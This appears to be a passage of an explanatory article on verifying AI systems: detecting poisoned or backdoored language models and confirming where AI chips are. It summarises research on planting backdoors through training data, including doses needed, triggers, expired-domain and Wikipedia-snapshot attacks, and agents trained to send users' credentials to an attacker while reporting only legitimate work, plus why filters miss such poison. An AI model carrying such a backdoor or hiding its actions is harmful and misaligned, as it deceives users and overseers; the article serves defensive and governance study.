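# Verifying AI systems: how to detect a poisoned model and how to check where AI chips are

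## What does it mean to verify a claim about an AI model or a chip?

In AI governance, verification means checking a claim about an AI system or the hardware that runs it. A company may claim that it trained a model on a particular collection of text, or that the processors it bought under an export licence are still in the country named in the licence. A regulator, auditor or customer who wants to know whether the claim is true may have good reason not to take the company's word for it. Two important claims are hard to check. One is that nobody has tampered with a model to make it misbehave when it receives a particular trigger, and the other is that an AI chip is where its owner says it is.

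The literature calls the party that makes the claim the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a design for monitoring large AI training runs, Shavit (2023) treats the prover as a "covert adversary", someone who may gain by breaking a rule but will break it only if they can still appear compliant. Under that assumption, a check only has to make getting caught likely enough to deter the prover. The verifier may be a government that oversees domestic companies and can fine or prosecute them, or a state checking another state under a treaty. In either case, Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate much as a financial auditor treats a refusal to share financial records.

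### Verification and assessment

Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) distinguish verification from assessment in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*. Assessment means finding out what a system is like, such as what it can do or what harm it might cause. Verification means checking whether a system matches a specific claim or meets a specific requirement. In their example, finding out what data a model was trained on is assessment, while confirming or refuting the claim that the developer trained it on a particular dataset is verification.

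A claim narrows the task, because the verifier can ask the prover for only the evidence that bears on it. Without a claim, an investigator would have to find out where a chip is. If the prover says the chip is in a data centre outside Frankfurt, the right measurement could support or rule out that location.

The distinction between checking a claim and running an open-ended search is hard to apply to poisoned models. "This model has no hidden behaviour" is a claim, but it covers every input that anyone might give the model, so checking it requires an open-ended search. One alternative is to check a narrower claim about how the developer made the model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what such a claim would contain: the identity and version of each dataset, the training code, the software environment, the settings (including the random seeds), the type of chip, the start and end times,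 and a fingerprint of the finished file. A verifier could in principle check each item, but even a true account would not show whether the listed data was itself sound.

### Making a model, and corrupting one

Current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple, connected calculating units. A model's weights are the numbers that record the strength of each connection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set these weights. They first collect and clean the training data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the network and adjust the weights to reduce its errors, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. They then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, to suit it to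 a task or shape how it responds. Different companies sometimes carry out different stages.

A trained AI model is a file of numbers. If the developer publishes it for anyone to download, the model is open-weight, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Developers who build on such a model inherit whatever flaws it has.

Developers do not write a model's behaviour into its weights by hand, and researchers can currently read only fragments of that behaviour from the weights. *AIBoMGen* (2026), which proposes a system for recording training runs, notes that people can also rarely tell from a model alone where, how or on what data its developer trained it. Developers publish "model cards" that describe these things, but without cryptographic checks or outside oversight, a model card is only the developer's statement.

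Poisoning exploits this opening. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. It reserves "model poisoning" for attacks in which the adversary controls the model and its parameters, as when a supplier adds malicious code to a model before passing it on. "Model poisoning" can also mean any deliberate corruption of a model through its data, training or weights. This broader sense suits a verifier better, because the verifier has the same finished file to examine in every case.

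A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the model meets a trigger, which is a word, phrase or situation the attacker chose. Suppose an attacker adds a batch of programs to a coding assistant's training data, and in each program the same odd comment line comes just before a security hole. The model may learn the association and write sound code except when someone includes that comment. A tester who does not know the comment has no reason to try it. NIST warns that defences rest mostly on experience. Cryptographers can prove that certain ciphers are secure under stated conditions, but no comparable proofs exist for the machine-learning methods in wide use, so developers adopt defences that appear to work and may later find that a new attack defeats them.

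### Chips and signed messages

An AI chip, also called an accelerator or GPU, is a data-centre processor for training and running AI models. Shavit gives Nvidia's A100 and H100, AMD's MI250 and Google's TPUs as examples, and distinguishes them from gaming cards such as Nvidia's RTX 4090. The two kinds differ largely in the speed of the links between chips. A large model does not fit in the memory of a single chip, so developers split it across hundreds or thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results. Each chip is still portable, and its owner can resell it or ship it abroad. Officials call it diversion when a legally exported chip ends up in a place or with a buyer that its licence does not allow.

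A chip that answers questions over a network has to show which chip it is. It usually does this with a digital signature, which relies on two mathematically linked numbers called keys. The secret key stays inside the chip, and the manufacturer publishes the public key. To sign a message, the chip computes a signature from the message and the secret key, then sends it with the message. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the message. Nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes this check without the secret key, and changing a single character of the message makes the check fail. An attestation is a statement about a chip's identity and state, signed by the chip itself.

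For long files, the device signs a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* uses hashes to tie claims about training to the exact bytes of a model, so a customer can check whether the claims are about the file they downloaded or another with the same name. In Shavit's design, a chip would occasionally hash the weights in its memory, sign the hash and send it to a server the verifier trusts. The developer would later have to produce a training record that explains those weights.

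A signature shows only that a person or device holding the key signed the message. A developer can sign a false account of its training data. If an attacker poisoned the model before the developer signed it, the poisoned file will still pass the signature check. A signed message also contains no evidence of where the chip was when it signed. Signatures are reliable only if the key stays secret, and Shavit reports that hardware-security specialists generally believe unlimited physical access is enough to undermine a chip's attestation. A chip's owner has that access.

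### Errors and samples

A check raises a false alarm when it flags something sound, and it misses when it passes something corrupted or diverted. When real cases are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections. For example, a scanner (a program that examines finished models for signs of a backdoor) might have a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and a miss rate of 10 per cent. If it checks 10,000 models, ten of them with backdoors, it will flag nine of the bad models and about a hundred good ones, so roughly eleven of every twelve flags will be wrong.

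Some tests give one-sided evidence, meaning they can prove that a problem exists but cannot rule one out. If a tester types a phrase and the model begins to write sabotaged code, the tester has found a backdoor. If a thousand phrases produce nothing, an untested phrase could still be the trigger. Likewise, an inspector who finds a restricted chip in a forbidden country has proved diversion, but one who finds none has learned only about the places they visited.

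Random sampling can turn a run of negative results into something firmer. Suppose that a share f of some stock of items is bad and that an inspector picks n items at random. Each pick has a chance of 1 − f of landing on a sound item. The chance that all n picks do so is 1 − f multiplied by itself n times, which makes the chance of finding at least one bad item

1 − (1 − f)^n

If one item in a hundred is bad, 100 inspections have a 63 per cent chance of finding a bad one, and 299 inspections have a 95 per cent chance. When the fraction of bad items, f, is small, a 95 per cent chance takes about 3/f inspections.

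The formula holds only if the picks are random, the stock is large compared with the sample, the inspector has a complete list to pick from, and every inspection of a bad item detects the fault. If inspections miss a share m of the bad items, f shrinks to f(1 − m). Similarly, a chip holds evidence of a forbidden training run only if it took part in the run and saved a snapshot of the weights during it, so Shavit multiplies the two probabilities before applying the formula.

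The number of inspections needed is manageable for large training runs. Shavit calculates that if an owner has 100,000 chips, 771 chip inspections a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of about 10^25 arithmetic operations within 30 days of its end. Catching a run the size of the one that trained GPT-3, a much smaller OpenAI model, would take about 24,300 inspections a year because it uses a far smaller share of the chips. Catching a 10^25 run anywhere in the world, among ten million faster chips (more than five times the 2022 stock), would take some 232,000 inspections a year by Shavit's estimate, or about 232 inspectors if each checks 1,000 chips a year. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

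This method can work for missing chips even though a smuggled chip will not turn up for inspection. A verifier with a list of serial numbers can pick from the list, and an owner who cannot produce a selected chip has to account for it. The method is very poor at finding poisoned text. If an attacker has placed 100 documents in a training set of a billion, f is one in ten million. A 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one of them requires about 30 million inspections, each by a reader who can recognise a poisoned document on sight.

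### Why rules on AI need both checks

Backdoors are ordinarily handled by software security specialists and smuggled chips by customs officers. Rules on AI connect the two problems because they have to bind developers whom the verifier may not trust, and those developers need hardware. Shavit compares this to nuclear energy, where the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a reactor or, with a longer run and a different configuration, for a bomb. The 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore relied on IAEA inspectors to check what states did with their equipment. Harmful and useful models likewise come out of the same kind of data centre and differ at most in the code and data used to train them. A verifier can't tell them apart by inspecting the data centre, and so has to examine the record of the training.

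That record covers only the chips the verifier knows about. A developer with an undeclared cluster could train the forbidden model there and hand over honest records for everything else. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a remedy called "compute accounting", in which the developer shows that its declared jobs add up to the full capacity of its data centres, leaving no room for a hidden job. This check is reliable only if the figure for total capacity is accurate, so the verifier must know how many chips the developer has and where they are.

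Models would still need to be checked even if chips were controlled. Shavit concedes that monitoring data-centre chips would not cover small-scale training, including much fine-tuning of existing models, and that copies of a finished model can spread undetected and run on consumer hardware. Someone could therefore plant a backdoor in a downloaded open-weight model without using a chip that any government tracks.

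### The open questions in 2024

On training data, Reuel and colleagues put four questions to researchers:

- how to verify that a developer did, or did not, train a model on a given dataset;
- how to verify that a dataset has certain properties, or does or does not include certain information;
- how to make membership inference, which estimates from a model's outputs whether a particular item was in its training data, work at large scale for a verifier who cannot see inside the model;
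- how to formalise the process of checking that a developer used licensed data correctly.

Reuel and colleagues point out that a clean dataset is not enough, since the developer may show the verifier one dataset and train on another. To address this, Choi and colleagues proposed proof of training data in 2023, in which the developer supplies records that tie the weights to the data. Reuel and colleagues found several gaps. The method can miss small additions of harmful data, which an attacker would use to insert a backdoor. It does not apply where the developer cannot know all the data before training starts, as in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from feedback on its own attempts. It also requires the developer to disclose data, weights and code to the verifier. In the assessment section of the same catalogue, they ask how anyone could reliably detect contaminated data in datasets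 of trillions of items, or without direct access to the dataset.

Verification was even less developed for chips. Reuel and colleagues wrote that nobody could know a chip's location or owner once it had left the exporting country, and that smuggling was straightforward. They asked how to verify the location of AI hardware, and how to make location mechanisms on the chip withstand GPS spoofing, the broadcasting of false satellite signals. Candidate methods included timing the messages between a chip and trusted servers, and setting a computing puzzle that only a large group of chips in one place could finish in time, which would show that the owner had not dispersed them. These methods help only if the verifier knows which chip is answering, so Reuel and colleagues also called for identifiers that are hard to fake. A manufacturer might engrave them during production, or rely on tiny random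 variations in each chip that act as a fingerprint. It was unknown how secure these identifiers would be or how much they would reduce performance. The non-technical alternative was to send people to inspect data centres.

Reuel and colleagues called many of the tools they discussed speculative and did not claim they would prove feasible. Later surveys are nearly as cautious about training records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) found only limited experimental tests of proof-of-training-data methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judged that developers could build chip-based training records in the near term using existing commercial security features, but that records able to withstand a determined adversary still needed research and development.

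## How is a model poisoned, and how little does it take?

Many people besides the developer can affect a model's weights. Strangers write the web pages used in pre-training, contractors write examples for fine-tuning, and suppliers provide finished models for others to build on. Someone may also have changed an open-weight model's weights and uploaded the new version. An attacker needs access at only one of these points. How much material the attack takes depends on where the attacker gets access and what they want the model to do.

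### Ways in

Anyone who can publish on the web can try to get text into pre-training data, but outsiders do not control which pages a crawler (a program that collects web pages in bulk) visits, or which of them the developer keeps. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a way around this. The publishers of large image datasets often release only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images afresh. When a domain on the list lapses, anyone can buy it and serve different images. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets of several hundred million images. They then trained a model on a private copy of LAION-400M with 1,000 images replaced, or 0.00025 per cent of the total. The attack had a 60 per cent success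 rate in making the model misclassify a chosen picture.

Their other method exploits the timing of Wikipedia snapshots, the periodic copies of the encyclopedia that developers train on. The snapshot software copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit a page shortly before it was copied. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but the edit would remain in the snapshot. After Carlini and colleagues reported both weaknesses, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets they had examined added hash checks, but three datasets released after the paper lacked them.

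Most pre-training text comes from ordinary websites that the attacker does not own. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that an attacker could get text into training data by posting comments on such sites. Of 181,857 pages in a recent web crawl, 3.4 per cent had comments. The researchers replaced the comments in stored copies of such pages with their own text. About 72 per cent of these insertions survived the software that reduces a page to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those then passed the filters behind Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Together, these figures give an attempt on a random page about a 0.13 per cent chance of success. Advertisements had almost no chance, because the crawler's copy of a page does not contain the ad's text. The researchers posted nothing on live sites, and they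 note that some may block automated comments, which would lower the odds.

Fine-tuning data comes from fewer people, namely the contractors a developer pays to write or grade examples and the volunteers who contribute to shared datasets. An employee with access to the training system could change the data, the code or the weights directly. A company that supplies a model has similar power over the customers who build on it. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites an ordinary example of this dependence. Cursor, a maker of coding software, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, another company's open-weight model.

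A model hub is a public site, such as Hugging Face, where anyone can upload weights. The uploader had full control of the training, and people who download the weights have mostly benchmark scores to judge them by.

### Does a larger model need more poison?

Researchers used to measure poison as a share of the training data. If the share determines whether an attack works, a model trained on more data is harder to poison. For a model trained on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words), a tenth of a per cent is a billion tokens, which is a lot of text for an outsider to plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The team came from the AI developer Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

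The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. A model's parameters are mostly its weights, and their number is the usual measure of its size. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio, and the researchers also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. Each poisoned document consisted of a snippet of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and a run of gibberish. They trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

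The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the output. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is; loosely, a value of 100 means that the average token had a 1 per cent chance of coming next. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, yet this twentyfold difference had no visible effect on the attack's success.

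Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a second behaviour, switching from English to German, which they planted by continuing to train an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, when they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that were followed by a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned ones the attack needed. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service.

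Random sampling is already a poor way to find poisoned documents, and it gets worse if their number stays about the same while training sets grow.

At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would have to try posting on about 190,000 web pages to get 250 comments into a training set, which is feasible with automated posting. But their comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so the two results together don't show that 250 comments would be enough to poison a model.

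The figure of 250 also applies to only one simple behaviour. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted a more damaging behaviour in an agent, a model that acts on a computer by issuing commands. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on pairs of conversations about software tasks. Each pair had a clean version with a system date before 2026 and a poisoned version with a date in 2026, in which the assistant also sent the user's credentials to an outside server but mentioned only the legitimate work in its reply. The fine-tuned model did this on at least 99.6 per cent of requests dated 2026.

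Pallakonda and colleagues then varied the mix of poisoned and clean examples over 161 training runs. The model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, whatever their share of the data, but often did from about 1,000 upwards. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model often sent the credentials without the trigger, which would expose the attack. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance, and in one group of four runs that differed only in their random seed, the success rate ranged from 23 to 99.7 per cent. The training error was nearly identical in all four, so someone reading the training logs could not have told which runs had worked.

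Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, needed only ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100 to make an open-weight model reliably write code with a serious security hole, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. This is a press account of a single demonstration, and it describes a different behaviour from the other two, so the counts of 10, 250 and 750 don't measure the same thing. There is stronger evidence that adding clean data does little to weaken the effect of a fixed amount of poisoned data, which both Souly's and Pallakonda's teams observed in controlled runs.

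### Does later training remove it?

Souly and colleagues tested their pre-trained models before post-training, which uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach a model to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and use tools. When they continued pre-training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. An attacker who can poison only the pre-training data needs a backdoor that lasts through everything the developer does afterwards.

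In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues reported that backdoors they had fine-tuned into a model could survive later safety training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues objected in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) that this experiment poisoned the model only after pre-training and used large amounts of malicious data, which few real attackers could supply. They therefore poisoned the pre-training data of models with up to 7 billion parameters, then trained the models on clean data to be helpful and harmless.

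Zhang and colleagues let the attacker control 0.1 per cent of the training data, a share they considered realistic because earlier work had estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect at the end of training. These attacks made models write gibberish when triggered, repeat confidential text from their instructions when triggered, or favour the attacker's chosen products or false claims without any trigger. The gibberish attack lasted even at 0.001 per cent. The attack that did not last was a trigger meant to stop a model refusing harmful requests, which was the closest of the four to the worry raised in *Sleeper Agents*.

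In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a harmful behaviour in models by poisoning only their pre-training data. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 per cent of it poisoned, and then turned each into an agent through three stages of clean post-training. The agent was meant to download and run a program from an address the attacker controls when it met a trigger. One trigger was a string of rare characters, and the other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which a user at that company might type during ordinary work.

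The 4-billion-parameter model ran the attacker's command on 92.7 per cent of test prompts with the file-path trigger and 10.5 per cent of those with the rare string. It almost never ran the command without a trigger, and it scored about as well as a clean model on ordinary tests. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any of them contained the command, reasoning that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times. But on this measure, an agent with a 1 per cent chance of misbehaving at each attempt would score about 28 per cent.

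Poisoned documents worked far better when they stated the planted rule in plain prose, such as a software note, than when they imitated a chat between a user and an assistant. The imitation chats reached only 3.2 per cent with the file-path trigger. The plain documents are also harder to filter out, because technical writing stands out less than stray chat transcripts.

The attack also took far more than 250 documents, since a 0.1 per cent share meant about 500,000. When Hu and colleagues cut the dose to 2,500, the rare-string trigger worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts, compared with 20 per cent at the full dose in the same series. Each result came from a single run, and the researchers did not test the more effective file-path trigger at low doses. So a small dose can have a small effect that survives post-training, but nobody has shown that a few hundred documents can make a model reliably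 take a harmful action this way.

The evidence conflicts on whether larger models retain poison better. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the success rate of the file-path trigger rose with model size, from 13.1 per cent for the smallest model to 51.9 and then 92.7 per cent. Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they planted a preference for one company over its rival, with no trigger, in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the poison shifted the rate at which a model favoured the chosen company by about 19 percentage points at every size. After fine-tuning on clean data, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of that shift and the two largest kept less than 15 per cent, even though the larger models had trained on more poisoned text in total. The most likely reason for the conflicting results is that the two experiments planted different behaviours.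 Ordinary fine-tuning examples never contain a rare trigger, so they do little to correct the response to it, whereas a general preference affects many kinds of answers, so ordinary examples are more likely to correct it. No one has yet tested this explanation by planting both behaviours in the same models.

Zhan and colleagues studied the case where the attacker is the supplier and hands over a finished model with a backdoor. Their agents leaked credentials when they met a certain comment in code. Clean fine-tuning by the customer cut the backdoor's success rate from 100 per cent to 8, 20 and 7 per cent in models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, with no clear trend by size. Reinforcement learning on real programming tasks then barely changed the rates, which ended at 7, 20 and 8 per cent. When the supplier had prepared the 7-billion-parameter model to withstand further training, the final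 rate was 76 per cent instead of 20.

None of these experiments planted a complex harmful behaviour in a frontier model through pre-training data alone. The largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned in pre-training had 13 billion parameters and learned to write gibberish. Hu and colleagues used smaller models. They expect frontier models, which are orders of magnitude larger, to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not afford to check. Their agents also reproduced one fixed command. They leave open whether poisoned web text could teach a coding agent to write a different, well-hidden flaw into each program, which users would find much harder to notice. Many developers now add a stage of training on high-quality text between pre-training and post-training, and its effect on a backdoor is also unknown.

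### Attempts outside the laboratory

All of these researchers poisoned their own models, and there is less public evidence of anyone poisoning someone else's. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* reports on a study from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists about the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that made a coordinated attempt to get AI models to repeat Russian propaganda. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, later found that popular chatbots cite the network's sites.

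This is reasonable evidence that someone tried to poison a model, but weak evidence that they succeeded. Many chatbots search the web as they answer, so they can cite pages that were never in their training data. To show that the campaign had changed any model's weights, someone would have to find the propaganda in a chatbot's answers with web search switched off, and then rule out the many other places the model could have picked up the same claims. Such an effect is plausible. ScienceAlert's *'Poisoned' AI Could Be The Future of Digital Security Risks* describes a January 2025 experiment in which researchers replaced 0.001 per cent of the tokens in a popular training dataset with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to repeat harmful errors.

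Some opponents of AI are also trying to spoil training data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reports that some people are calling for the internet to be flooded with misleading text, and that artists are using Nightshade, which subtly alters images to make them harder for AI systems to learn from. The intent is well documented, but it does not show that any commercial model has become worse.

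General sabotage of this kind is also harder than planting a backdoor. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that a language model's overall quality falls as the share of corrupted text in its training data rises. Campaigners who want to make future models useless would therefore have to produce more corrupted text as training sets grow, while someone planting a backdoor would not.

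Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had already used their expired-domain method by searching two image datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. In the first, they found one such domain, owned by a speculator who was showing advertisements. In the second, LAION-400M, they checked a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most altered images, and none appeared malicious. The search covered downloads up to August 2022 and only this method of attack.

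## Can poisoned data be caught before training, or shown to be absent afterwards?

Carlini and colleagues could search two datasets for hijacked domains because they knew what that attack looks like. But a developer checking all of its training data has to find perhaps a few hundred documents among hundreds of millions, without knowing their form or purpose. Even if the developer shows a regulator a clean dataset, the regulator still needs evidence that the developer trained the model only on that dataset.

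### Records of where data came from

Some checks look only at where a document came from. A provenance record lists each file's source, supplier and date, along with a hash of its contents. Anyone who later receives the file can recompute the hash, which will differ if even one byte has changed. Checking hashes blocks the expired-domain attack on image datasets, because if the domain's new owner swaps in a different image, its hash won't match the record and the downloader can discard it. The check also rejects some harmless images, because a website that resizes an image changes its hash.

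A hash can reveal only changes made to a file after the hash was computed. If a Wikipedia snapshot already contains a vandal's edit when it is hashed, every exact copy of the snapshot will contain the edit and still match the hash. Poisoning through comments, which Graf and colleagues studied, raises a similar problem, because a record that names a newspaper as the source of a page does not identify who wrote the comments under the article.

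In *Data Portraits* (2023), Marone and Van Durme proposed that developers publish a compact "sketch" of their training data, which others could query to check whether the data contained a given example. Because a query needs a specific passage, these sketches would help only after someone had discovered a poisoned document. They would then show which models had trained on it.

### Reading the documents

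The obvious alternative is to read the data, and people can read only a sample. Suppose an attacker has got 250 poisoned documents, the number that was enough for Souly and colleagues, into a training set of 100 million, and the developer pays people to read 100,000 documents picked at random. The poisoned share f is 0.0000025, so the chance of drawing at least one poisoned document is

1 − (1 − 0.0000025)^100,000 ≈ 0.22

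or about 22 per cent. At two minutes a document, the reading would take one person about two working years. For a 95 per cent chance, the readers would need to get through about 1.2 million documents. These figures also assume that readers recognise poison whenever it comes up. If they overlook half of it, the 22 per cent falls to 12.

Software can read every document, so finding poisoned ones doesn't depend on luck. A filter that wrongly flags 1 per cent of 100 million documents discards a million good ones, but the developer keeps 99 million and doesn't need to find out which of the discarded documents were really poisoned. Missing poisoned documents is more serious than discarding good ones. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, so a filter would have to catch at least 150 of their 250 to defeat it, and the attacker could respond by planting more.

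Developers already remove duplicates, usually by comparing hashes or looking for long runs of shared words. This would catch an attacker who published the same page hundreds of times. It would do little against the documents that Souly and colleagues used, which can have little in common besides the trigger. It would also do little against a comment pasted under hundreds of different articles, because the resulting documents would be mostly different.

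Outlier detection software converts each document into a list of numbers that represents its content, then flags the documents whose numbers are far from the rest. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three such detectors, set to flag the most unusual 2 per cent of examples, on 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples and 100 poisoned ones. It also tested an AI model that judged the quality and safety of each example. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, whereas flagging 2 per cent at random would have caught about two on average. The poisoned examples were fluent, relevant to the subject and free of harmful content, so they were not unusual in any way the detectors measured.

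Classifiers work better when the developer knows the subject it wants to exclude. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter for removing text related to biological threats from pre-training data. The filter first searched each document for terms on a blocklist, a step that takes little compute and so makes the method practical for a whole pre-training set. Documents with no more than two of these terms, about 92 per cent of the total, were kept without further checks. Many pages that use the terms are ordinary biology, so a small language model, fine-tuned on some 198,000 labelled documents, helped to sort the rest. But poisoned data has no fixed subject. For example, the software notes that Hu and colleagues used to teach an agent to run an attacker's program would contain no terms from a blocklist about pathogens.

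Poisoned data also doesn't have to contain what a model learns from it. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), altered text that made up less than 0.005 per cent of the training data taught a model a secret sequence that appeared nowhere in that data. The researchers wanted to help dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data without permission. An attacker could use the same technique, and a developer who searched the data for the sequence would not find it.

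### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an even harder case, which they called subliminal learning. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) summarises the version that later appeared in *Nature*. The researchers prompted GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to prefer a certain animal or tree, and had this "teacher" write sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student named the teacher's favourite more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for a student whose teacher had no favourite. When a teacher behaved harmfully, its student also began to give harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model.

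The finding matters because developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested whether a trait could pass between models through ordinary prose whose meaning was fixed in advance. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, to love a particular animal, then had it write many paraphrases of 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. A second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the original meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

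The student named dolphins 19 percentage points more often than a student trained on paraphrases from a neutral teacher, and eagles 11 points more often. The shifts for wolves and elephants were two or three points, and the shift for owls could have been due to chance. The researchers also had a teacher that preferred dolphins paraphrase sentences that insulted them. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points, so adding text that contradicts an unwanted trait may not cancel it.

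Others doubt that the channel is robust. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers to add to them. A setting called the rank controls how many. In their open-weight models, traits generally passed best at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. The traits also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's question. One student model named wolves in 50 per cent of answers under the system prompt it had trained with, but in only 13 per cent with no system prompt, not far above its starting rate of 9 per cent. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot tell whether LoRA also explains the GPT-4.1 results.

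An attacker who supplies data usually can't choose the customer's fine-tuning method or system prompt, so this fragility would be an obstacle. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried to build a version that depends less on these choices. They prompted a teacher model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, while giving short answers to everyday requests. They deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target, then every answer that an AI reviewer rated as even slightly favourable to it. The remaining answers, such as a converted temperature or a three-word definition, looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise.

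This time the preference passed between models from different companies. GPT-4.1 named Reagan in 80 per cent of its answers to questions about its favourites after Draganov and colleagues fine-tuned it on answers from Google's Gemma-3. Models trained on clean answers almost never named him.

The researchers then tried to filter out the poison. They told an AI reviewer how the attack worked and which target it promoted, but it flagged at most 5.8 per cent of the poisoned answers for any target. A filter that looked for unusual word frequencies flagged at most 5.4 per cent. Less informed versions of the two filters flagged 7.8 and 3.6 per cent of a clean dataset, so these detections were little better than noise. Yet both caught every example of an older attack that inserted a conspicuous trigger word. In these tests, a filter mostly caught either nearly everything in an attack or hardly anything,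 probably because documents made for the same attack resemble each other.

Paraphrasing every answer with another model had more than the marginal effect that Draganov and colleagues describe. In GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller student, it cut mentions of Reagan from 78 to 24 per cent and mentions of Catholicism from 66 to 32 per cent, though mentions of the United Kingdom rose from 36 to 52 per cent. It weakened most of the attacks on that model but did not reliably stop any of them. In another test, they filtered the data with a classifier trained on poisoned samples from the four targets, which no real defender would have. The filtered data no longer planted a preference for Stalin, but it still planted the other three.

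*Phantom Transfer* requires an attacker to control far more of the training data than the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues. The main datasets were entirely poisoned, and in a separate test the strength of the effect depended on the poisoned share, so 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. Someone who slips comments into a web crawl could not reach such a share, but a company that sells fine-tuning data could. The planted behaviour was only a preference, although Draganov and colleagues also used a half-clean dataset to make a version in which mentioning Reagan triggered a preference for Catholicism. They did not formally test whether human readers could spot a pattern that the software missed.

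Some countermeasures don't involve filtering. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes "inoculation prompting", which adds to the training examples the instruction that produced the trait. The developer has to know or guess that instruction. Another method compares models trained on several datasets for the same task and suppresses any trait that only a minority of them show. This helps only if most of the datasets are clean, and it leaves the trait in the affected models.

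### Tracing a behaviour back to its data

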